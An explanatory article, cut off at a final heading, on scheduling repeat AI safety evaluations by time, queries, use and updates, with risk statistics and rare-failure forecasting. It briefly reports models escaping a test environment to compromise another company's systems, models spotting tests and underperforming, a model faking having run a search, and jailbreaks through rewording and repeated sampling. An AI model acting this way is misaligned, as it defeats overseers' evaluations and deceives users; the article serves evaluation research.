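# When to Repeat Safety Evaluations of AI Systems: Time, Queries, Deployment Use and Updates

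## Why a safety evaluation has to be repeated

A safety evaluation is a set of tests, and a judgement based on them, of the harm an AI system could do. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and governments and outside testers run them too. The system includes the trained model and the instructions, tools and filters around it, because those also affect the output.

Capability tests measure what the system can do, such as find and exploit a software flaw, when someone tries hard to make it. Propensity tests measure how it tends to behave when left to its task, such as whether it deceives users or goes beyond its instructions. Safeguard tests measure whether trained refusals, output filters and other protections hold against people trying to bypass them.

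One kind of evaluation result provides little evidence about the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that proving a system can complete a task does not show when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, distinguishes danger from disobedience, since an obedient model may help a malicious user do harm and a model may break rules while trying to be helpful.

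### What a result depends on

Each evaluation result applies to one version of the system. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) strictly defines a version as one fixed configuration of model, settings, instructions and tools. Editing a prompt creates a new version, and so does a provider's change to a hosted model, even if the model's name stays the same.

The difference between versions can be large. In an experiment on AI peer review, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) gave the same papers and instructions to two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. Changing the prompt and surrounding software moved a given model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between the two versions never fell below 43 points. Judging papers is not a safety test, but the experiment shows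 how differently two models from one product line can behave on the same input.

The result also depends on the testing method, and above all on elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do through prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or more computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that the outcome of red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, varies with who the testers are, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use. Putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get past safety training. A finding that a model cannot do something therefore means only that particular testers, with a particular amount of effort, did not get it to do so.

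A safety evaluation also depends on an assumed pattern of use. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. Tests often leave out the users, tools and permissions of the real setting, and a safeguard may be deployed before anyone has tested it under the permissions it will have to contain.

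### How a result stops applying

A sound result can lapse because the system changes, because the world around it changes, or because use outgrows what the testers assumed.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) followed the first of these over 13 months. Models from several providers played a venture investor who reads a startup pitch and decides how much to invest. The pitch stayed fixed while the founder's name and university varied. By September 2025, a year after the first audit, providers had retired two of the four original models and withdrawn a third from the access route the audit had used. The fourth was still available under its old name, but its pattern of bias differed significantly when given the same prompts. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but by only about four fifths as much as before. Facchini interprets the difference as the result of changes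 on the provider's side, but did not identify the cause.

That was a fairness audit, but similar evidence exists for harmful behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Retained memory, tool policies and workflows can also alter behaviour without any change to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. For this reason, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing the complete configuration that will go into service.

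A safety evaluation can become outdated even if the system doesn't change, because the world around it does. CSIS describes an attacker who already has some of the expertise, money, materials and access needed to cause harm, and a model that supplies some of what is missing. On this account, if any of the other resources becomes easier to obtain, the same model leaves the attacker closer to causing harm. The tests themselves also become outdated. The Next Web (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to be hard for years are "saturated in months", meaning that leading models score near the top. A saturated test can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a merely capable one.

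Finally, a system's use can change in ways its evaluation did not assume. A hospital may buy a tool to support doctors' decisions and later let it make some of them. According to *Update Opacity* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system when its intended purpose changes, even if the software has not changed. The number of users can also grow, and a failure rate that looked harmless for a thousand users may not be harmless for a hundred million.

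### Triggers, lighter-touch evaluations and full assessments

A re-evaluation repeats all or part of a safety evaluation on a system that has already had one. A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires a re-evaluation once it is met, such as reaching ninety days since the last test or adding a new tool. Setting the condition in advance means that people don't have to argue during the week of a product launch about whether to test.

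A repeat evaluation can be lighter-touch or part of a full assessment. A lighter-touch evaluation is a cheap, mostly automated test that developers run often to decide whether they need a fuller one. A full assessment includes identifying risks, testing, estimating the risk and deciding whether it is acceptable. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for advanced models, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, makes the same distinction and suggests at least 20 business days for most of the evaluations in a full assessment.

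Because some tests are expensive, a report from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, recommends a tiered strategy that reserves the most rigorous and costly ones for only some models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes an evaluation company whose client wanted a harder cybersecurity test built on unpublished software flaws, each of which can sell for $50,000 to $100,000.

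Recommendations differ on what should trigger a repeat test. Facchini wants re-audits to follow changes to the model rather than a fixed interval. CSIS asks government agencies for both recurring evaluations and reassessment after material changes. The choice depends mainly on whether the tester can tell that the model has changed. A developer knows when it has altered its own model, but a company that rents the model through an online interface may not, so a rule that requires tests only after changes may never lead that company to retest. Facchini acknowledges this problem and wants providers to announce changes and customers to check continuously.

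### Three things to count

Apart from changes to the system itself, a schedule can run on three measures.

Calendar time is the time since the last evaluation. Queries served is the number of requests sent to the system since then, with each request counted once however much work it triggers. Deployment use is how much and in what ways people use the system. It covers the number of users, the actions agents take, the computation used for each task, the permissions the system holds, and how far people rely on it. Calendar time and queries served are each a single number, but deployment use has several measures, and one can rise sharply while the others stay flat.

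Suppose two hypothetical systems are tested on the same day and observed for one week. One is a chatbot that answers a million short questions. The other is an agent, a system that carries out a task by taking its own actions, and it receives a single request to reorganise a company's software.

| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 1 week | 1 week |
| Queries served | 1,000,000 | 1 |
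| Actions on outside systems | 0 | 5,000 |
| Permissions | none | change files, run code, send email |

A monthly schedule requires no test of either system that week. A rule of one test per 100,000 queries requires ten tests of the chatbot and none of the agent, which could run for years at this rate without reaching the threshold. A rule of one test per 1,000 actions requires testing the agent but not the chatbot. The agent passes this threshold five times within one request, so someone has to decide whether to interrupt it.

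Trails this long occur in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, Hugging Face then had to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events. None of this activity would have appeared in a count of customers' queries, because no customer was involved.

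### Per-query risk, cumulative risk and severity

Per-query risk is the probability that a single query leads to a given harmful behaviour. Cumulative risk is the probability of at least one harmful event over a stated period or number of queries. Severity is how bad the event is if it happens. The figures below assume that queries are independent and that each has the same per-query risk.

| Situation | Per-query risk | Queries | Cumulative risk | Loss per event |
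|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% | $100 |
| Ten times the use | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.5% | $100 |
| Worse version, original use | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 9.5% | $100 |
| Wider permissions | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% | $100,000 |

In the second row, the system is unchanged, but greater use has raised the chance of an event more than ninefold. In the third row, use is back at its starting level, but an update has made each query ten times as risky, so the cumulative risk is the same as in the second row. In the last row, both probabilities match the starting point, but an event would do more damage, for example because the system can now make payments where before it could only draft them.

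These rows call for different responses. The worse version needs a new measurement because the old per-query figure is false. With ten times the use, the old figure is still true, but the decision that the risk was acceptable has lapsed. Repeating the same test may add little, because a test of 1,000 prompts has only a 9.5% chance of producing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 queries. The developer needs to run a larger test or reconsider the decision. With wider permissions, the developer needs to reassess how much harm a failure could do and check whether the failure rate has changed.

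The per-query figure can be misleading when queries differ in size, as with the chatbot and the agent. If each of the agent's 5,000 actions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing serious harm, its one query carries a risk of about 4.9%. If each of the chatbot's million answers has a 1 in 10 million chance, the cumulative risk is 9.5%. The agent's per-query risk is nearly half a million times higher, but the two systems' total risks for the week are within a factor of two of each other.

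### The assumption behind any schedule

Testing at intervals protects people only if a test detects a dangerous change before the change does harm. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out the conditions for this in *Declare and Justify*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that presents an argument and no experiment.

To assess an existing model, evaluators list the ways it could cause harm, design stand-in tasks ("proxy tasks") for each, and try to get the model to perform them. If it fails, they infer that it is safe to release. This inference assumes that the list of threats is complete, that a model that fails the proxy task would also be unable to cause the real harm, and that the evaluators got the model to show its full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is human misuse. They see no current way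 to justify them when the danger is a system acting on its own, because it might find ways to cause harm that no human would think of.

For future models, evaluators watch for precursor capabilities, lesser skills that should appear before the dangerous ones, much as basic programming should come before writing code with a sophisticated hidden back door. Here the paper lists seven assumptions:

1. The evaluators have considered every relevant threat from the next models.
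2. The proxy tasks measure the precursor skills well.
3. The dangerous capability cannot appear without the precursors.
4. The evaluators draw out the precursor skills in full.
5. The gap between precursor and danger is wide enough, and testing frequent enough, to catch the warning sign first.
6. The evaluators track everything that raises capability, including data, model design and algorithms as well as training computation.
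7. Their forecasts from all this are accurate.

The fifth governs the interval between tests. Suppose a precursor appears the day after a test and the dangerous capability follows twelve weeks later. If a new round of testing starts every four weeks, takes four weeks to run and is followed by two weeks of acting on the result, the developer finishes two weeks before the capability appears. If testing is quarterly, the next round starts after the capability has appeared.

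But the twelve weeks are only an example, and nobody knows the real figure. Barnett and Thiergart write that no method exists for predicting the size of the gap, or even whether there is one, because both capabilities could arise together. Developers' policies can be vague about this too. One promises more frequent testing if the "safety buffer" becomes inadequate, but doesn't say what the buffer is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that policy 10% for evaluation frequency.

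Some of the other assumptions fail in ways that repeating the evaluation cannot fix. A proxy task that measures the wrong thing will still measure the wrong thing when it is run again. A model that recognises a test and underperforms on it can do so every time, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to. Repetition helps when results have gone out of date, but when they were wrong from the start, evaluators have to change the test. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems, takes a modest step in that direction by proposing to check each update against a permanent set of old cases and a fresh set of new ones.

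Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and defend them to outside experts, and to halt development where the defence fails. Since they also think several of these assumptions can't be justified today, this would stop much of the work at the frontier, which many developers would not accept. But developers could publish their assumptions even without the halt. For example, a developer that tests every four weeks is assuming that four weeks is a safe interval between tests, and it can at least state that assumption.

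A schedule should specify what to count, the count that triggers a test, and which test to run. "Every 90 days" specifies only the first two. A complete rule might be to run the automated cybersecurity tests after every 100,000 agent actions, and to carry out a new full assessment if the score has risen by more than five points since the last one.

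## How risk grows with the number of queries served

Queries are the easiest of the three measures to treat mathematically. Suppose, as in the earlier table of cumulative risks, that queries are independent and that each has the same per-query risk, p. One query passes without harm with probability 1 − p. All of n queries pass with probability 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one harmful event is

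1 − (1 − p)^n

If n queries each have an independent probability p of causing a failure, the probability of at least one failure is close to np as long as np is small, so ten times the queries bring roughly ten times the risk. As np grows, the probability rises more slowly because it cannot exceed 1. It reaches about 63% when np is 1 and 95% when np is 3.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that serves a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output. The system would produce one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, because some days have two or more and others have none.

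The formula still holds when some queries are riskier than others, as long as the queries are independent draws from one population of requests and p is the average risk across that population. It doesn't hold when someone sends the same request repeatedly or when failures come in clusters, as they can with agents.

The formula also shows why a test can miss failures that will appear in deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) considers a hypothetical model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts has about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, while a deployment that serves ten billion will include about a hundred.

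### What a clean test allows

Suppose a developer runs m tests and sees no failures. If the true risk per query is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^m. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of p that makes this probability less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)^m equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So m tests without a failure rule out a risk above about 3/m with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

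A system that completes 3,000 tests without a failure could still have a per-query risk of 0.001. At that risk, the chance of at least one failure reaches 10% after about 105 real queries and 50% after about 693. To keep the chance below 10% over n queries, with the same confidence, a developer needs about 28n tests without a failure, or about 28 million for a deployment of a million queries.

The true risk may be far lower than this worst-case bound, but the bound rests on two favourable assumptions. The first is that the graders notice every failure. If they catch only one in ten, 3,000 clean results rule out only a risk above 0.01. The second is that the test prompts resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way on both. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked a model to tell tests from real use. It labelled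 at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the rule of three can understate the risk in real use.

Plain testing can't feasibly measure the rarest harms. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) puts the infeasible range at probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. By the rule of three, ruling out a risk above one in a billion with 95% confidence would take about three billion tests with no failures.

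### Forecasting from near-failures

A pass-or-fail test discards information. Two prompts may both draw a refusal, although one would draw a harmful answer once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, recover some of this information by measuring elicitation probability, the probability that one fixed query produces the behaviour in question when an answer is sampled. They use it to define three kinds of risk for a deployment of n queries:

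- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n queries produces the behaviour when each gets a single answer. It is the cumulative-risk formula with a separate p for each query.

Aggregate risk can be high even when worst-query risk is low, because many small probabilities add up.

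To forecast these, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let Q be the score that one query in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are:

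log(1/n) = aQ + b

The slope a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to larger values of n. Because log(1/n) is the same as −log n, solving for Q gives

Q = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints this equation with the opposite sign on b, which does not follow from the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum, who build on the method, give the version above. Turning the score back into a probability then gives a power law:

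−log p = C × n^(1/a), where C = e^(b/a)

Suppose the slope is −3 and the worst of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability p of 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 times as many queries, −log p for the worst query is divided by 10, the cube root of 1,000. In base-10 logarithms, it falls from 4 to 0.4, so p rises to 10^(−0.4), or about 40%.

| Queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
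| 10,000 | 1.4% |
| 100,000 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 40% |

With the sign as printed, the same line would give 99.9% for the worst of the original 1,000 queries, where the test had measured 0.01%. Forecasts made with that sign would have failed badly, so the error is probably only in the printed equation.

The forecast in this example depends heavily on the slope, which comes from only ten points. For a million queries, the forecast is 19% with a slope of −4 and 75% with a slope of −2.

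### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained only to be helpful, wrote 100,000 queries for each question. The researchers measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each were to answer with one particular harmful sentence. They made forecasts from evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries. For worst-query risk, the simulated deployments had 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

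The comparison method, a log-normal baseline, fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, average error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, share underestimated | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency, average error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
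| Aggregate risk, average error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The ten-score method's worst-query forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. A developer who relies on one forecast can't tell which group it belongs to. Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude.

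The method did better in two other settings. When the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for the key information, the average error for worst-query risk was 0.17. They also wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and tested whether any of them would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in that test was 0.06. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it acts freely.

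All the tested models date from 2024. No attacker in the experiments adjusted a query after seeing a refusal, and the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source. For worst-query risk, the largest deployments were 900 times the size of the smallest evaluation set, but a real deployment can be millions of times larger than its test.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on less convenient queries: real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They measured how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was below the true worst case. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

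Part of the error in any such forecast is noise from having few points, but with ten points this noise tends to push the forecast up. Underestimates have other causes. The scores may curve upwards beyond the tested range, so that a straight line falls short, or the deployment may contain a rare kind of query that the test set lacks, so that the line describes only the common kinds. In a game where users try to extract a password from a model, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, and the average squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

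Better curve fitting can't make up for a missing kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum instead fine-tune the model until its highest risk scores lie on a line. This cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two artificial settings. A gentler form of the training cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts. But the training needs deployment-sized sets of scores, and it changes the model, so the developer has a new version to evaluate.

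### Replaying real traffic

Evaluators can also avoid missing kinds of query by taking the queries from real use. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, cut off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then checks the reply for misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checks real traffic, so anyone with access can compare the forecast with the outcome.

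The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The replay's forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the categories of disallowed content also covered by OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts, the replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, however, it did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same, largely because many of them did.

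The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A million replies would therefore contain about 352 cases rather than 17. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live system. Engineers can reduce these differences.

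Replay is still limited by sample size. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million. By the cumulative-risk formula, the chance is 9.5%. They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one deployment than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. A constant p is therefore only an approximation, even within a single model's deployment.

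### Repeated attempts at the same request

An attacker who wants a particular answer can keep asking for it. Angell and colleagues simulated this by drawing 10,000 answers to each of 313 plainly harmful requests from five small models with public weights. They used no jailbreaks, which are special wordings designed to get past a model's refusals.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: most likely answer only | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
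|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers drew few samples, but to more requests when they drew over 1,000. Ordinary rewording also changed the risk. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, and one paraphrase raised that chance to 19%.

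The percentages do not carry over to the leading commercial models, which are much larger than these. But for those models too, a test that samples one answer per request can't distinguish a request that always fails from one that succeeds on the thousandth try.

Risk grows differently when an attacker repeats the same requests than when each query is new. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. Averaged across many requests with different values of p, that chance shrinks more slowly, because the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain. Suppose half the requests succeed once in ten attempts and half once in 10,000. After 100 attempts at each, an attacker has succeeded on about 50% of them. Applying the average success rate to every request would give 99%.

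*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), an early study of such attacks, found a curve of this slower kind. The attack success rate after N attempts roughly follows −log(success rate) = aN^(−b), with a and b fitted separately for each model. This fit made it possible to forecast success from a tenth of the samples. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) directly models how success rates vary across requests, using a beta distribution estimated from a few attempts per request.

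Researchers still disagree about the shape of the curve. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) derives a power law for weak attacks and a much faster, exponential approach to full success for strong ones. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that the data do not follow a clean power law, and that growth only appears to become exponential because the datasets are small. Any finite set of requests has a hardest one, and once it is the only one that has not yet succeeded, the average success rate must follow that request's exponential curve. Until this is settled, forecasts far beyond the number of attempts actually made deserve little trust.

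Total queries are therefore a poor guide to this risk when scheduling evaluations. The total is the same whether a million queries come from a million ordinary users or are repeated attempts at a hundred harmful requests. A developer can count repeated or near-identical requests separately and use that count to trigger a dedicated test.

### What failure-free use proves

Every query a deployed system serves adds to its operating record, the evidence from real use, including use without observed failure. How much confidence should a long clean record give?

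One answer starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any use. After m clean uses, the probability that the next n are also clean is

(m + 1)/(m + n + 1)

The probability of n more clean uses after m clean ones is the average of (1 − p)^(m+n) over all values of p, which is 1/(m + n + 1), divided by the average of (1 − p)^m, which is 1/(m + 1). When n equals m, this is just over one half, so a million clean uses give about even odds that the next million will also be clean. For 90% confidence, the developer can look ahead only about one ninth as many uses as have already been clean.

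Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same result for software running over time in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer begins with no useful knowledge of its failure rate, the chance that it survives a further time t is t₀/(t + t₀), so it has a 50:50 chance of lasting another t₀. They considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in civil aircraft. An observer without prior knowledge would need to see a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years, for even odds of another billion.

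Only strong prior knowledge can shorten the testing needed. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand. They show that the observer must believe almost from the start that the system meets this target, and they insist that such a belief needs a scientific foundation.

Later work has studied how few assumptions an assessor needs to make. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. They then search all the priors that fit those beliefs and report the least favourable conclusion. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the approach to cases where one test result may influence the next.

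How much a failure-free record can show depends heavily on whether the assessor believes the system might be unable to fail in the relevant way. Suppose an assessor gives this a 50% chance and has no view about the failure rate if the system can fail. After m uses without failure, the chance of m more is at least 83%, even under the least favourable prior consistent with that belief. Without the belief, the least favourable figure is zero, however long the record. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) answers the complaint that such results are too cautious by arguing that they show which unfavourable claims the evidence has not ruled out.

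It is hard to defend the belief that a language model will never give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues found that, for many prompts that models appeared to refuse reliably, there was a small but real probability of a harmful answer. The even odds from the uniform prior are therefore a moderate estimate, and a cautious assessor could justify a higher probability of failure.

Harmful answers can also go unnoticed, so a clean record does not show that none occurred. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned system could behave harmfully in ways that evade an automated judge. A user who wanted a harmful answer may never complain about it.

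A failure sharply lowers the chance of a long run of clean uses afterwards. With a uniform prior, a record of s clean uses and one failure gives about a 25% chance that the next s uses will be clean, and about a 50% chance that the next 0.41 × s will be. Repairing the fault does not automatically restore the earlier odds. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can introduce a new fault of any size.

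After a repair, a developer can restart the count of clean tests or keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing. The 2025 paper on conservative assessments cites earlier work by Littlewood and Wright which found that keeping the record is more conservative. Under a uniform prior, whether this is true depends on when the failure came. For the earlier target of 95% confidence that p is below 0.001, restarting requires 3,000 clean tests. Keeping the record requires about 4,240 further clean tests if the failure came on the 500th test, but only about 1,840 if it came on the 2,900th. A cautious developer would use whichever number is larger.

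### Reviewing at each doubling

With the uniform prior, the chance of a first failure before the next review depends on the ratio of new queries to those already served. Ten thousand more queries therefore matter far more after the first ten thousand than after a billion, when their effect is trivial. In the power law of Jones and colleagues, each doubling of the number of queries likewise multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor, about 0.79 when the slope is −3. Both suggest scheduling reviews by multiples of past volume, most simply each time cumulative volume doubles.

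A smaller multiple gives more safety for more work. The table assumes a uniform prior and a clean record up to each review.

| Growth in volume between reviews | Chance of a first failure before the next review | Reviews between 1,000 and 1 billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (doubling) | 50% | about 20 |
| 50% | 33% | about 34 |
| 11% | 10% | about 131 |

By comparison, a rule of one review per 100,000 queries would require 10,000 reviews over a billion queries. About 9,900 of them would come after the ten-millionth query, when each new batch adds less than 1% to the record.

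The 50% in the table reflects a lack of knowledge, not a measured failure rate. It is tolerable for failures that a developer can observe and correct. For a harm that must not happen even once, neither 50% nor 10% is acceptable, and a clean record alone cannot justify continued use.

Doubling also puts reviews too close together at first and too far apart later. A service that handles a billion queries a day passes its first million in under 90 seconds, so a large provider would have to begin with a limited release or set the first review at a volume that its pre-release tests can support. At a steady rate of use, a system reviewed after one year would next be reviewed at two years and then at four, leaving gaps long enough for its evaluation to go out of date for other reasons.

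Developers can use a forecast to decide whether a review should happen earlier. Jones and colleagues suggest using theirs during deployment to estimate how much longer a system can run at low risk. In the earlier example, the slope is −3 and the worst test query is at 1 in 10,000, so a developer who wants no query above 10% would reach that limit at about 64,000 queries. If the developer reviewed the system at each doubling, the review after 50,000 queries would come at 100,000, which is too late.

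### Whether more queries justify another test

Serving more queries does not change the model, so p stays the same and repeating the same test will give much the same result.

The objection is right about the repeat test. Suppose a system passes 3,000 tests before release and then handles a million representative real queries without a failure, under monitoring that would have caught one. By the rule of three, the operating record now rules out a risk above about three in a million. Even if the risk is exactly that high, another 3,000 tests would have less than a 1% chance of revealing it, so the developer would be paying to learn almost nothing.

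But a volume trigger can call for a larger test instead of a repeat of the original, aimed at failures too rare for the original to detect. Sampling methods make this possible with fewer samples than the rule of three implies. Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model answers a given request harmfully by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of it and then correcting for the difference between the two. They could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. The method requires access to the model's weights, which developers have but most customers don't.

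The trigger can also prompt a new forecast. Real traffic contains kinds of query that were missing from the original test set, which explains some of the underestimates that Schwarzer and Niekum describe. Williams and colleagues suspect that the most recent traffic gives the best predictions. A forecast made after a million real conversations therefore uses better data than the one made before release, even if the model is identical.

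Or it can call for a new decision on the old evidence, as in the earlier example of tenfold use. Suppose a developer estimated the risk at one in a million per query and released the system expecting 100,000 queries, which meant a 9.5% chance of at least one harmful event. At a million queries the chance is 63%, and at ten million an event is almost certain. The developer may decide to add a safeguard, restrict access or accept the higher risk, none of which requires another test.

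Whether that decision is needed depends on how the developer originally set the limit. If the limit is a rate, such as no more than one harmful answer per million, growth in volume alone can never breach it, and the objection holds. If the limit is a number of events, such as no more than one a year, growth will eventually breach it unless the rate of harmful answers is zero. A rate may be reasonable for offensive language. For help with a biological weapon, the limit has to be on the number of events, because each one harms the public no matter how many harmless queries the system also answers.

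## How risk grows with the extent and kind of deployment use

The formula for cumulative risk assumes that each query independently carries the same risk. In real use, people give a system longer tasks and wider permissions, copy each other's tricks and come to rely on its output. Any of these changes can raise the risk even if the number of queries stays the same.

### What a count of queries leaves out

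For a system that takes actions, the expected number of harmful events is roughly

users × tasks per user × actions per task × probability that an action does harm

A count of queries reflects the number of users and how many tasks each user sends, but not how many actions the AI system takes per task. If the number of users doubles, each user sends twice as many tasks, and each task involves five times as many actions, queries rise fourfold but expected harm rises twentyfold, assuming expected harm per action stays the same.

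Averages can hide this kind of growth. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked in each turn before it stopped or a user interrupted it. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models cannot fully explain it. The percentile fell partway back after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

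Risk also depends on the kind of user. CSIS points out that the same model can pose very different risks when used by a novice, a trained expert, a well-equipped organisation or a state, because each already has different resources. User counts don't capture this difference, since a thousand new school pupils raise the total as much as a thousand new virologists.

Permissions can change for many users at once without a new model. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, so an automated check now approves most actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the company's own evidence that this is safer. In one study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the automated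 check blocked 89%.

The testers also became less careful during a session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own code, so they may have cared less than real users would. Even so, a safety evaluation that relies on human approval could underestimate the risk in long sessions.

### Harm in proportion to use

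The number of independent accidents grows in proportion to use, as long as the developer measures an agent's use in actions. The earlier reasoning about queries then applies to actions. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions that agents took through its API, the interface that connects customers' software to the model. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If one in a thousand irreversible actions were a mistake, a million actions would produce about eight irreversible mistakes, and ten million about 80.

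### When one success is shared

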